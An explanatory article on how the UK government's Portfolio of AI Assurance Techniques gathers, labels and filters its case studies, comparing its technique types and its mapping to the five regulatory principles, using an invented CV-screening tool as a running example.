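# How the UK Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques classifies its case studies

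## What the portfolio is and how a case study enters it

The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques is a collection of case studies on GOV.UK, the UK government's website, about how organisations check whether AI systems deserve trust. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched it on 7 June 2023. It has a guidance page, which explains AI assurance and describes the main techniques, and a search page, where readers can filter the case studies by sector, type of technique and four other sets of labels.

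The guidance page for DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria. These criteria can come from regulation, technical standards or the organisation's own values. Because the definition includes communicating, a test whose results never leave the development team meets only part of it.

Each case study also has labels for the most relevant of the five principles in the government's March 2023 white paper (a formal policy proposal) on AI regulation. The principles are fairness; safety, security and robustness; accountability and governance; appropriate transparency and explainability; and contestability and redress.

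### Why the government built it

The work began in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body founded in 2018 that was part of DSIT by the time of the launch. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), CDEI argued that AI needed a market of specialists who check other people's claims, much as accountants do, so that buyers who cannot inspect an AI system have grounds for deciding whether to trust it. Parts of that market already existed, but CDEI considered them fragmented and immature.

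CDEI then spent a year asking companies what held them back, through ministerial roundtables, a symposium with the technology trade association techUK, interviews, and an online survey of people in recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. The resulting report, *Industry temperature check* (2022), reported that companies in all three sectors lacked knowledge and skills, and that participants wanted a library or repository showing techniques in use. CDEI's launch announcement, *From principles to practice* (2023), justified the portfolio mainly by the finding that firms that wanted to assure their systems often did not know which techniques existed or how to apply them to their own case.

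The survey supports this less evenly than the announcement suggests. Respondents rated lack of awareness of techniques as a high-priority barrier in finance, a medium one in recruitment and a low one in vehicles, though CDEI noted that its recruitment sample was smaller. The lack of signposted best practice ranked high in both finance and vehicles, and it is probably the better argument for a collection of case studies. A firm could learn the term "bias audit" from a glossary, but it would need an example to see how another firm ran one.

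### Size and owners since 2023

The portfolio opened with fourteen case studies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Computer Weekly's *CDEI publishes portfolio of AI assurance techniques* named the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), Nvidia, Shell and the auditing firm Babl AI among the contributors. CDEI planned the next batch for September 2023, according to Scott's *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*.

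A later post by Whittaker, a Burges Salmon lawyer, in *AI assurance techniques*, put the number at 72. The post is undated, but it credits the portfolio to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), a name CDEI took only in February 2024, so the count most likely dates from 2024 or early 2025. GOV.UK's technical documentation, on its page *Document type*, gives an undated count of 75 case-study pages in the site's search index. Nearly all the growth in these counts seems to have come in the first two years. The collection is also small compared with the industry it samples, the UK's AI assurance market, which the government put at 524 firms in November 2024, as Computer Weekly reported. Some contributors have several entries. FairNow, for example, has at least three, including "NYC Bias Audit With Synthetic Data".

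The organisation behind the portfolio has also changed. In January 2025, RTA's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that DSIT was dividing up the unit's work and moving AI assurance to a new AI Opportunities Unit. Eight days later, DSIT published a second listing for the portfolio, *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2025), which still described RTA as a directorate within the department. That October, the minister Ian Murray confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), that RTA no longer existed as a distinct directorate.

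The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT in July 2026. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that AI regulation would pass to an enlarged business department, while Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* placed the AI minister in the Cabinet Office. AI assurance may well move to the business department too, though this is a guess based on the general division of duties. The search page's latest public update, dated 9 April 2026, predates the dissolution and carries DSIT's name.

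techUK, the portfolio's other founder, is to lead the industry advisory group of a government-backed AI Assurance Consortium. In *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, techUK still lists the portfolio's launch among its credentials.

### From submission form to published page

The first case studies came in through an online form, techUK's *AI Assurance case studies*, which techUK and CDEI opened in 2022. It had seventeen questions, and six of them required an answer. Applicants had to:

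- name the organisation using the technique;
- choose the sector on which the case study focused;
- choose a category for the technique;
- select the key functions of the AI system under assurance;
- describe the technique in at most 200 words;
- select the regulatory principles to which it was most relevant (still proposals at that point, and six in number).

All the other questions on the form were optional. They covered why the organisation had chosen the technique, at what stage of the system's life it was used, who carried it out, and who would act on the result. They also covered the technique's main benefits and the other techniques and business processes used alongside it. The last question was about the main limitations, with the lack of clear thresholds to evaluate against given as an example. The form had no question about whether anyone outside the organisation had checked the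 account.

techUK kept the contact details and passed the remaining answers to CDEI, whose staff would "sift and quality assure" them. The form also gave the basis for the sift: relevance to AI assurance, to AI trustworthiness and to the proposed principles. Relevance is a modest test. On that wording a technique that works poorly could pass, provided it was recognisably an assurance technique. CDEI may have been stricter in practice, since the form told applicants that techUK might put them in touch with CDEI to expand on their answers.

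After the launch, the submission route became simpler but less transparent. CDEI invited organisations in any sector to get in touch by email, and DSIT kept that arrangement. DSIT's guidance page gives an email address for submissions but doesn't list any questions or criteria.

A published case study follows a template clearly based on the form. It gives the background and a description of the technique, followed by a short text for each relevant principle, the reasons for the approach, its benefits and limitations, and links to further material and standards. A stock closing section points to the rest of the portfolio and to the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that tracks technical standards for AI. The template has no separate headings for the lifecycle stage or for who did the checking.

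Case studies are still in the contributor's voice after editing. In an entry about its own product, Advai Insight, Advai says under "Why we took this approach" that the tool gives senior managers what they need to make informed decisions without technical training. It then lists helping senior managers make informed decisions as the tool's first benefit.

Contributors are less consistent about reporting limitations. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* acknowledges that its method depends on information from suppliers, who may be reluctant to share everything with a government customer. This limitation could make the whole method fail. FairNow's *Conversational AI and Chatbot Bias Assessment*, which the OECD has republished, usefully warns that the assessment does not measure a chatbot's safety or security, then says the company follows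 the latest research to reduce such gaps.

The links at the end of a case study can matter more than the prose, because readers can use them to start checking it. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* links to its code, a journal article on the method and a report on a trial of it in digital mental healthcare.

### The six filters

The search page has six filters, with 56 values in total. Four of the required questions on the 2022 form correspond to filters, though not one to one.

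| Filter | Values | What it describes | Question on the 2022 form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | 9 | The kind of AI technology | None |
| Sector | 18 | The industry concerned | Required |
| Principle | 5 | The white paper's principles | Required |
| Key function | 10 | The part of a business the AI system serves | Required |
| AI assurance technique | 11 | The type of check, such as bias audit or certification | Probably the required "category" question |
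| Approach | 3 | Technical, procedural or educational | None, unless "category" meant this |

The first filter, "Use case", lists technologies: big data analytics, data-driven profiling, natural language processing and generation, image recognition and video processing, machine learning, deep learning, virtual agents or conversational interfaces, robotic process automation and decision management, and robotics and autonomous vehicles. The name is confusing because a use case usually means a purpose, such as screening job applications, and Whittaker uses the phrase for the case studies themselves.

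The nine labels overlap a good deal. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is a kind of machine learning, yet the two have separate labels. A reader who selects "machine learning" will miss a deep learning case study unless somebody gave it both labels. Most current language and image systems also use deep learning, so a chatbot could reasonably be given one label or four.

The list was also out of date as of spring 2026, with no value for generative AI or for AI agents in the current sense of systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The value "virtual agents" meant chatbots. But the portfolio contains case studies on newer systems. *Document type* gives examples such as CarefulAI's method for improving prompts to large language models and an audit by the testing company Resaro of testimonials written by a language model. A reader looking for such entries has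 to guess which older label they were filed under, probably "natural language processing and generation".

The sector filter takes its values from the UK's Standard Industrial Classification, the list of economic activities that government statisticians use. They run from agriculture (Section A) to other services (Section S), with energy and utilities merged into one. The key function filter covers activities within a company, so a bank that uses AI to sort job applicants belongs to the financial sector, but the function is human resources. Other functions include research and development, customer services, supply chain management and risk management. "Manufacturing" appears in both filters, as an industry and as a function. The form asked for the functions of the AI system under assurance, but a company selling an assurance tool might well tick "risk management" by mistake because that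 is what its own tool is for.

Approach is the broadest filter and the least explained. DSIT mentions "technical, procedural and educational approaches" without defining them. Presumably, a technical approach tests the system or its data, a procedural one works through an organisation's rules and reviews, and an educational one trains people. According to Computer Weekly, Digital Catapult, one of the launch contributors, described "ethical upskilling and tool development" for start-ups, which sounds both educational and technical. The third term seems to have been unsettled at first, because Scott, writing for CDEI in 2023, listed "socio-technical" approaches instead of educational ones, alongside technical and procedural.

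Two of the form's optional questions, on the lifecycle stage and on the role of whoever carried out the technique, never became filters. DSIT's guidance page has a general table of which techniques suit which stage, from scoping to retirement, but readers cannot search for case studies from a particular stage, such as live operation. The lack of a role filter is a larger loss, because one would have let readers separate developers checking their own systems from outsiders checking someone else's.

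### Suppliers describing their own products

A company that writes up its own technique has an obvious reason to present it favourably. CDEI described the general problem in its 2021 roadmap, well before it built the portfolio. It warned of "ethics washing", in which companies commission or carry out assurance selectively to help their reputation and leave the real sources of risk alone. It attributed this to the commercial interests of companies that build and deploy AI, which can conflict with the need for reliable assurance. It concluded that, without independent verification, a company's checks on itself, or checks between a supplier and its customer, will in many cases be too weak to justify trust.

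Computer Weekly raised the same worry when it covered the launch. It cited a November 2022 report by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, on "audit-washing", where companies assess themselves, or outside auditors judge them against goals the companies chose.

A portfolio entry is an account of the checking, usually written by the people who did it or who sell it. Babl AI, for example, audits automated hiring tools as an independent third party, but its case study describes its own auditing service, so the account is hardly independent. Other people do rely on such entries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), which called the AI assurance landscape fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc, cites the Babl AI page.

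The way CDEI recruited contributors makes some bias likely. Its *From Roadmap to Reality* (December 2022) advertised the portfolio as a chance for companies at the cutting edge to "showcase" their approaches. Firms with a product to sell have much more reason to accept than firms whose audits went badly or found nothing useful, though readers might learn more from those audits.

DSIT states on the guidance page that inclusion in the portfolio "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the ...", and that the aim is to show the range of options that currently exist. This disclaimer is a fair answer for the problem that CDEI set out to solve, since someone who does not know that bias audits for chatbots exist can learn that, and roughly how they work, from a company that sells them. It is much less help to a buyer choosing between two suppliers. The buyer sees each supplier's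 best account of itself, screened by government and published on a government website, and could easily read more into that than DSIT intended.

In September 2025 the government addressed independence directly with a roadmap for trusted third-party assurance. According to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap*, the roadmap focuses on independent companies that check AI systems and does not cover companies' internal functions. Such independent companies also contribute to the portfolio, where they still write their own entries.

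## The types of assurance technique and where the list came from

The portfolio's search page lists eleven types of assurance technique, but the guidance page defines only eight. Both lists come from two earlier ones that CDEI drew up in 2021.

The first appeared that April in CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a blog post that split assurance into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it could do. CDEI made the distinction partly because people were using "audit" for both. It considered independent third parties essential to compliance assurance, but thought a company could carry out risk assurance itself, with or without outside expertise.

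Some of the ideas behind CDEI's list had already been published. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, sorted ways of examining algorithms by when they happen, who does them and which field they come from. It traced one of them to audit studies in social science. CDEI traced its "bias audit" to the same kind of study, citing experiments in which researchers send out equally good CVs under a white British-sounding name and a South Asian-sounding one. CDEI may have borrowed from the earlier report, but the only evidence for that is the resemblance.

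In December 2021, the extended version of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's roadmap replaced the two families with nine types on a spectrum. Impact assessment is at one end, for harms that are uncertain, hard to observe in advance and require judgement to assess. Formal verification is at the other end, for things that can be measured objectively and with a high degree of certainty. The portfolio's guidance page repeats the roadmap's definitions almost word for word but leaves out risk assessment. The search page restores it and adds two more types.

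| Type | Blog, April 2021 | Roadmap, December 2021 | Guidance page | Search page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Risk family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact evaluation | Risk family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias audit | Risk family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance audit | Compliance family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certification | Compliance family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal verification | Compliance family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
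| Conformity assessment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data assurance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Assurance warranty | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accreditation | Compliance family | No | No | No |
| Ongoing testing, including red teaming | Risk family | No | Undefined table column | No |

Dropping accreditation made sense because it checks the competence of the checkers, not the AI system. Dropping the two families was a greater loss because they had shown which checks need an outsider. Of the eight definitions on the guidance page, only the one for certification requires an independent body.

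### The eight defined types

To illustrate how the types differ, suppose a retailer buys a tool that reads CVs and sorts applicants into those to interview and those to reject. The retailer, its supplier and all the figures about them below are invented.

**Impact assessment** is used to anticipate a system's effects on people, their rights or the environment. Before buying the tool, the retailer would ask who it could disadvantage, such as applicants with career breaks, and write down what it will do about that. The output is usually a document with a list of safeguards. A real example is the Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which guides employers through an assessment with their workers, using a charter with ten dimensions of good work as the criterion. An initial proportionality check helps decide whether a full assessment should follow.

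**Impact evaluation** addresses the same kind of question once the system is in use. After a year, the retailer could compare the people it hired with those it hired the year before, and check what happened to the applicants with career breaks. Clear examples are scarce. The example in CDEI's roadmap was an impact assessment that the Council of Europe was designing to be repeated, so that later rounds would include some evaluation. IFOW's method is similar, with a feedback loop that starts at deployment.

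**A bias audit** examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias. Say the CV tool selects 40% of men for interview and 30% of women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits* describes a service that calculates these ratios for hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits. The service flags ratios below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, so it would flag the CV tool. For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor first works out what share of each group scored above the median. A ten-point gap could plausibly be chance with 100 men and 100 women, but almost certainly isn't with 1,000 of each.

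The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. The women who applied may have had less experience on average, or the tool may have scored them lower than men with the same experience. Resaro used a method that can distinguish between these explanations when it audited a tool for a government agency in Singapore. The tool uses a language model to help teachers write testimonials for students. Resaro generated testimonials for invented students with similar achievements but different gender and race, then scored the texts for sentiment and formality and sorted their adjectives into seven categories of gender stereotype. It then used regression analysis to check whether gender or race affected these measures when the other attributes were held constant. Both entries describe bias audits, but Holistic AI's compares outcomes between groups while Resaro's compares the treatment of similar people,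 so a tool could pass one and fail the other.

FairNow's audit for the New York law uses synthetic applicants, so the employer doesn't have to share confidential records. According to the entry, which the OECD has republished as *NYC Bias Audit With Synthetic Data*, such data may lack some of the nuance of real applications. Gerchick et al. (2025), who collected 44 published audit reports under the law, note that even some auditors have argued that these audits are not holistic evaluations of hiring tools.

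**A compliance audit** reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies or outside rules. If the retailer has promised that a person will look at every rejection, an auditor could pull 50 rejections and check the log for each. Babl AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* is an example. The company under audit tests for bias, assesses risks and uploads the documents. Babl AI's auditors inspect them, interview staff, look at samples of the test data and then give an opinion of pass, minor remediations or fail. Babl AI admits that, because the method relies on documents, companies can lie or alter test results in ways its auditors can't detect.

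**Certification** also compares something with a standard, but an independent body makes the comparison and attests to the result. The standard has to exist first. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) noted that many AI standards were still unfinished, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. That standard has since come out, and UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify organisations against it. If the supplier of the CV tool were certified this way, the certificate would cover how the supplier manages its AI work but would be little evidence that the tool picks good applicants. In the portfolio, Babl AI also calls its audits certifications.

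**Conformity assessment** checks, before a product enters the market, that it meets the requirements set for it or the claims made about it. If the supplier advertises that the tool can read CVs in English and French, an assessor would test that before the first sale. The method comes largely from product testing, as BSI's Tim McGarr explains in ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act’s conformity assessments*. Under that act, a system that passes receives a CE mark. The clearest case study is BSI's *EU AI Act Readiness Assessment and Algorithmic Auditing*. BSI is a notified body, which means it is officially authorised to assess products for the EU market, and it already reviews the AI components of medical devices.

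**Performance testing** measures a system against a target or benchmark set in advance. Suppose the supplier promised that the CV tool would sort 95% of CVs correctly, and it gets 970 right in a test on 1,000 randomly chosen CVs. That is 97%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the tool meets the target. If it got 97 right out of 100, the margin would be about 3.3 points, and the true rate could be below 95%. Somebody also has to define "correctly". If it means agreeing with the retailer's recruiters, the tool can score well by reproducing their prejudices. The case study here is Citadel AI's *Citadel and BSI partner to provide comprehensive AI assurance techniques*. One of the company's products stress-tests models with unexpected inputs before release, and another monitors live systems for changes in the data that make them perform worse.

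**Formal verification** uses mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a stated requirement. For example, the supplier might want to show that an extra year of relevant experience never lowers an applicant's score. It could test this by taking 1,000 random applicants, adding a year of experience to each and comparing the scores. Even if all 1,000 pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 300 people in every 100,000. A proof would cover every combination of values that the tool accepts. The portfolio has no obvious case study of formal verification, but CDEI's roadmap gave the example of Imandra, a company whose reasoning software aims to verify properties of algorithms mathematically.

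### What a proof can cover

According to CDEI's roadmap, nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair. This is right about fairness in the everyday sense, but a supplier could try to prove that a tool meets a narrow definition, for example that changing only an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score. People would still disagree about whether that definition captures fairness, and a tool that met it could still indirectly give women lower scores by penalising career breaks. CDEI had made much the same point in its blog post, where it doubted that any single concept of fairness would be completely accepted in all contexts.

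Proofs about ordinary software have traditionally taken a lot of expert work. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, for example, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write some proofs of this kind in a form that a computer can check, which should reduce the work. For the CV tool, such a proof could show that no file below a certain size will crash the program that opens it.

It would not show that the tool judges applicants well. Engineers can work out what conventional software does from its source code, but the design of a machine learning system determines how it learns, not what it learns, according to the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems. Verification tools exist for neural networks, but their robustness guarantees hold only for small regions around individual points, according to another page of the guidance, which also describes a technique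 for checking larger regions. A proof for one small region could show that a tiny change to one applicant's data leaves the decision the same, but it wouldn't cover the next applicant.

### The three labels without a definition

The guidance page doesn't define risk assessment, data assurance or assurance warranty. The roadmap defines risk assessment as looking for risks that could disrupt the business doing the assessment, such as damage to its reputation. For the CV tool, a risk assessment would cover the consequences for the retailer if a newspaper reported that the tool rejects mothers, while an impact assessment would cover the consequences for the mothers. The omission of risk assessment looks like an oversight, since the government's February 2024 guidance includes it among its key techniques, according to techUK (2024).

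DSIT comes closest to defining data assurance on the guidance page when it describes a programme run by the Open Data Institute. It uses the term there for processes that increase confidence that data will meet a specific need and that the organisations handling it are trustworthy. The retailer might ask whether the CVs used to train the tool resemble the ones it receives, and whether the supplier had permission to use them.

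Unlike the other techniques, an "assurance warranty" is not a way of examining an AI product. Armilla, which sells one, first assesses a product and gives it a badge, Armilla Verified, which has its own case study in the portfolio. If a product with the badge misses its performance targets, the buyer gets its investment back. The buyer has a reason to take the assessment seriously, since someone loses money if it is wrong. The warranty compensates only the buyer, not, for example, an applicant whom the product wrongly rejected.

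### Where the types overlap

DSIT defines conformity assessment to include testing, inspection and certification, but performance testing and certification also have their own labels. The software in the Citadel AI entry, for example, tests models for robustness and fairness and can generate a report for conformity assessments, so one piece of work could reasonably get three labels. Babl AI describes its audits as compliance audits, certifications and bias audits "simultaneously". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) treats audits as a possible part of a risk or impact assessment, and IFOW's impact assessment requires technical audits.

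CDEI seems to have expected this, since the submission form that techUK ran let applicants tick every category that applied. Carruthers (2024), in *A Look at Advai’s Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI*, reports that each of Advai's eight entries has several technique labels, and argues that good assurance needs such a mixture. Even if it does, multiple labels make the filter less useful. Someone who selects "bias audit" may get entries in which bias is a side issue, and adding up the entries under each label would count many more than once.

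The guidance page's lifecycle table raises problems of its own. For every technique, the stages it marks form an unbroken run:

| Technique | First stage marked | Last stage marked |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Scoping | Live operation and monitoring |
| Compliance audit | Scoping | Retirement |
| Certification | Data gathering and preparation | Live operation and monitoring |
| Conformity assessment | Modelling and design | Live operation and monitoring |
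| Formal verification | Modelling and design | Live operation and monitoring |
| Performance testing | Modelling and design | Live operation and monitoring |
| Bias audit | Development | Live operation and monitoring |
| Impact evaluation | Live operation and monitoring | Retirement |
| Other ongoing testing | Scoping | Retirement |

Two of these rows don't fit the definitions well. Conformity assessment happens before a product enters the market, but the table marks it for live operation. DSIT may have had in mind a new version of a product already in use, though it doesn't say so. The definition of a bias audit includes bias in the input data, yet the table leaves the data-gathering stage blank. For the CV tool, checking at that stage would take the least work, because the supplier could find out whether most of the past hires in the training data were men before it trained the model.

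"Other ongoing testing" has no definition and no search label. It is probably a remnant of the 2021 blog post, where "ongoing testing" included red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Red teaming still appears in case studies. The Alan Turing Institute's template for documenting AI systems in national security has a space for red teaming results, and Advai attacks language models to find their weak points. Readers who want examples have to look under other labels, and performance testing is perhaps the most likely one.

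Assurance cases have no label either. ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes an assurance case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that gives confidence that a system has a particular quality. Industries such as energy and transport have used assurance cases for decades, mostly to argue that something is physically safe. The platform built by the Alan Turing Institute and University of York extends the method to ethical goals such as fairness. It guides project teams step by step through building the argument as a diagram. Teams can start from a template and share their cases for comment. The developers warn that doing this properly can take a lot of time and involve many people.

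None of the eleven labels describes an assurance case well, because it mostly organises the results of other techniques. For the CV tool, the main claim might be that it treats men and women fairly. The team could support this with two further claims, that a person reviews every rejection and that the impact ratio is at least 0.8. The compliance audit would supply evidence for the first. The bias audit found a ratio of 0.75, so the second claim fails, and the team would have to fix the tool or find a better argument.

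## How case studies are mapped to the white paper's five principles

While the technique labels describe what an assessor does, the principle labels describe the goals that the work could serve. They come from DSIT's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. DSIT wrote the principles for existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority, to apply in their own fields with the powers they already had. The principles had no legal force of their own, so a company that ignored one would face legal consequences only if it also broke an existing rule, such as the ban on discrimination in the Equality Act 2010.

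### What the principles ask for

| Principle | What DSIT expects | A technical standard DSIT lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | AI systems work reliably and securely throughout their life, and somebody keeps identifying and managing the risks | ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | The relevant people get suitable information about a system and can understand how it reaches decisions, in proportion to the risk | IEEE 7001, on transparency |
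| Fairness | AI systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes | ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias |
| Accountability and governance | Organisations oversee the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of responsibility | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI |
| Contestability and redress | Where appropriate, people can contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm | None |

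The fairness principle covers data protection, consumer law and competition law, so a pricing tool that exploited vulnerable customers could fall short of it even if it treated men and women identically. How much transparency is "appropriate" depends on who needs the information. In DSIT's example of a self-driving vehicle, an engineer needs to understand how the system makes decisions to improve it, while a passenger needs to know only enough to use it safely. After a crash, a regulator may need enough detail to work out who was responsible.

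The principles also omit environmental sustainability. A few respondents to the government's 2022 call for views pointed this out, and in the white paper DSIT put the subject outside the framework's scope. But DSIT's guidance page for the portfolio includes environmental effects in its definition of an impact assessment, so an assessment of a system's electricity use would have a technique label but no obvious principle.

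In Part 4 of the white paper, DSIT promised to launch a portfolio in spring 2023 to show how businesses were using assurance techniques and how these "align with the AI regulatory principles". When the portfolio opened that June, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) explained that the principles state outcomes and that techniques help to test whether a system achieves them. For the retailer's CV tool, the impact ratio of 0.75 is evidence about one such outcome, fairness.

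DSIT suggested regular testing under the safety principle, and impact assessments and audits under accountability. It suggested no technique for contestability and redress.

### Six draft principles become five

The first applicants to the portfolio used techUK's submission form to choose which of the government's proposed principles their technique was "most relevant to". The form linked to the policy paper of July 2022, which had six principles. DSIT reduced these to five in the white paper by merging safety with security and robustness, because the ideas overlapped so much. It also expanded on robustness and governance, gave more weight to accountability and responsibility, and revised all the definitions.

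An early applicant's answer of safety or security would fit easily under the merged principle. An answer of accountability is harder to place, because the final principle covered more than the one the applicant had read. DSIT doesn't explain on its guidance page who converted these answers or how.

The problem probably didn't affect much of what readers now see. The form had no question about how a technique served each principle, so those explanations must have come from somewhere else, and at least some were written after the white paper. Citadel AI dates one of its remarks to May 2023, a month before the portfolio's launch. IFOW discusses the white paper directly and argues that work is a context of its own, with a common set of laws that regulators don't fully cover.

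### Labels for searching and texts for explaining

Each case study is labelled with one or more of the five principles so that readers can search by principle. The labels don't show how much of an entry is about a principle, so an audit entirely about fairness can have the same label as a software platform with fairness as one of twenty features.

The explanations are usually in a section headed "How this technique applies to the AI White Paper Regulatory Principles", with a short text for each principle the contributor considers relevant. They vary a good deal in length. On accountability, Advai has one sentence about its dashboard, while IFOW has six points, including naming the people who would sit on an internal oversight body.

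The Alan Turing Institute and University of York have no section in their entry on assurance cases explaining how it relates to the principles. They list all five in a single sentence and state that their platform "supports and aligns with" such frameworks. A reader who found the entry through a principle label would have to work out how the entry relates to that principle.

### Two frameworks for security work

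The Alan Turing Institute's entry on national security is one of the more careful ones. It describes a template, called a system card, that a supplier and a government customer fill out with evidence before the customer deploys an AI system. The institute makes a case for four of the principles:

- For safety and security, the card has a section for evidence on the supply chain, cybersecurity standards and data hosting.
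- For transparency, it gives suppliers instructions on what to share, and proposes contract clauses that would oblige them to share it.
- For fairness, it asks for performance figures broken down by demographic group.
- For accountability, it recommends who should answer for the decision to buy or deploy a system, and discusses independent oversight of those decisions.

These are specific enough for a reader to check against the full framework. But the transparency is mostly between the supplier and the customer, while DSIT's definition also covers the people a system affects, who should be able to get enough information to enforce their rights. The institute proposes that the security services be more open about how they buy AI. This would help outsiders scrutinise the services, but it would do little to help someone a system had wrongly flagged.

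The institute wrote nothing on contestability and redress. The omission is understandable, since people seldom know that an intelligence agency has used AI to assess them. But a system card could still record what evidence would be available to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the UK court that hears complaints about the intelligence services.

*Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI)* is a framework for police forces. CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, developed it with Europol after consulting more than 6,000 citizens in 30 countries. A police force assesses itself against twelve principles and receives an "AI Accountability Agreement", which it can use to show what it has done to comply.

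Sheffield Hallam University's entry has texts under all five of the white paper's principles, but it opens with a warning that the example "does not relate directly to UK regulatory principles". The most likely explanation is that the framework tests against its own twelve principles, which only partly match the white paper's. Transparency, explainability and redress appear in both lists. None of the twelve is called safety or fairness, and the texts on those two principles are among the weaker ones. The university writes under safety that police forces will be able to do their own due diligence. Under fairness, it discusses compliance with the law, human rights and privacy, but does not describe a test for bias. DSIT defines fairness broadly enough to allow this, but a reader who filtered for fairness might well expect a bias test.

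Holistic AI's entry on bias audits for New York has an almost identical warning, so the wording may come from CDEI's editors. If so, they don't seem to have applied it consistently, because Resaro's entry on an audit for an agency in Singapore has no warning, although that case is also foreign.

### What eleven case studies cover

The comparison also includes three entries from companies that sell assurance to other companies. Lumenova AI describes a platform for managing AI risk. Holistic AI's *Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform* describes a similar product, and its *Audits* entry describes custom audits. These bring the comparison to eleven of the 75 case studies counted under *Document type*. The table records whether each contributor wrote about a principle, which may differ from the labels on the entry.

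| Case study | Safety | Transparency | Fairness | Accountability | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFOW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sheffield Hallam University | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advai, Insight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lumenova AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alan Turing Institute, national security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Citadel AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
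| Holistic AI, audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holistic AI, platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holistic AI, New York bias audits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resaro | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alan Turing Institute and University of York | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **9** | **10** | **10** | **9** | **4** |

Contestability and redress is the least covered principle in this group. All six entries that cover only some of the principles omit it. The four contributors who included it wrote about all five principles, so some of them may have just filled in every heading.

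The figure for the whole portfolio could be quite different. Three of the eleven entries come from one company, and even a random sample of eleven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The testing company Qualitest's work for NHS England is at least one more candidate, since the health technology news site HTN reported that it took all five principles into account.

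Only two of the four texts on contestability describe something that an affected person outside management could use. IFOW proposes a workplace forum where representatives of the workers who use the new technology could challenge it. Sheffield Hallam expects police forces to have independent and transparent procedures for challenging decisions. Advai writes that its tool helps an organisation's own "stakeholders" decide when to retrain or withdraw a model, which might fix a fault but leaves the decision with the organisation. Lumenova AI writes about understanding how AI systems reach decisions but mentions no way to appeal against one.

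### Why an appeal is hard to test

Most of the techniques in the portfolio examine an AI system, but an appeal happens largely outside it. Suppose the CV tool rejects a woman who took a career break. To contest the decision, she has to know that software was involved, find out roughly why it rejected her, reach somebody who can reverse it, and get an answer while the job is still open. A bias audit might help her if the retailer published it, but she could still have nobody to complain to even if the tool had a perfect impact ratio of 1.

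Explanations are more useful to her. DSIT treats transparency as a precondition for redress, which may be why Lumenova AI wrote about explainability under the redress heading. But transparency doesn't guarantee redress, since a retailer could explain every rejection clearly and still refuse to reconsider any of them.

People's rights to contest AI decisions come mainly from the law. UK data protection law, for example, lets them contest some fully automated decisions. DSIT said its framework would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage, and asked regulators to tell people where to take their complaints. Assurance companies therefore have no standard to test against.

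An auditor could still test an appeals process by following 30 complaints from rejected applicants and recording how many reached a person, how long each one took and how many rejections that person overturned. In the portfolio's terms, this would be a compliance audit if the retailer had a policy on complaints. Few firms among these eleven entries seem to offer it.

### Relevance, evidence and compliance

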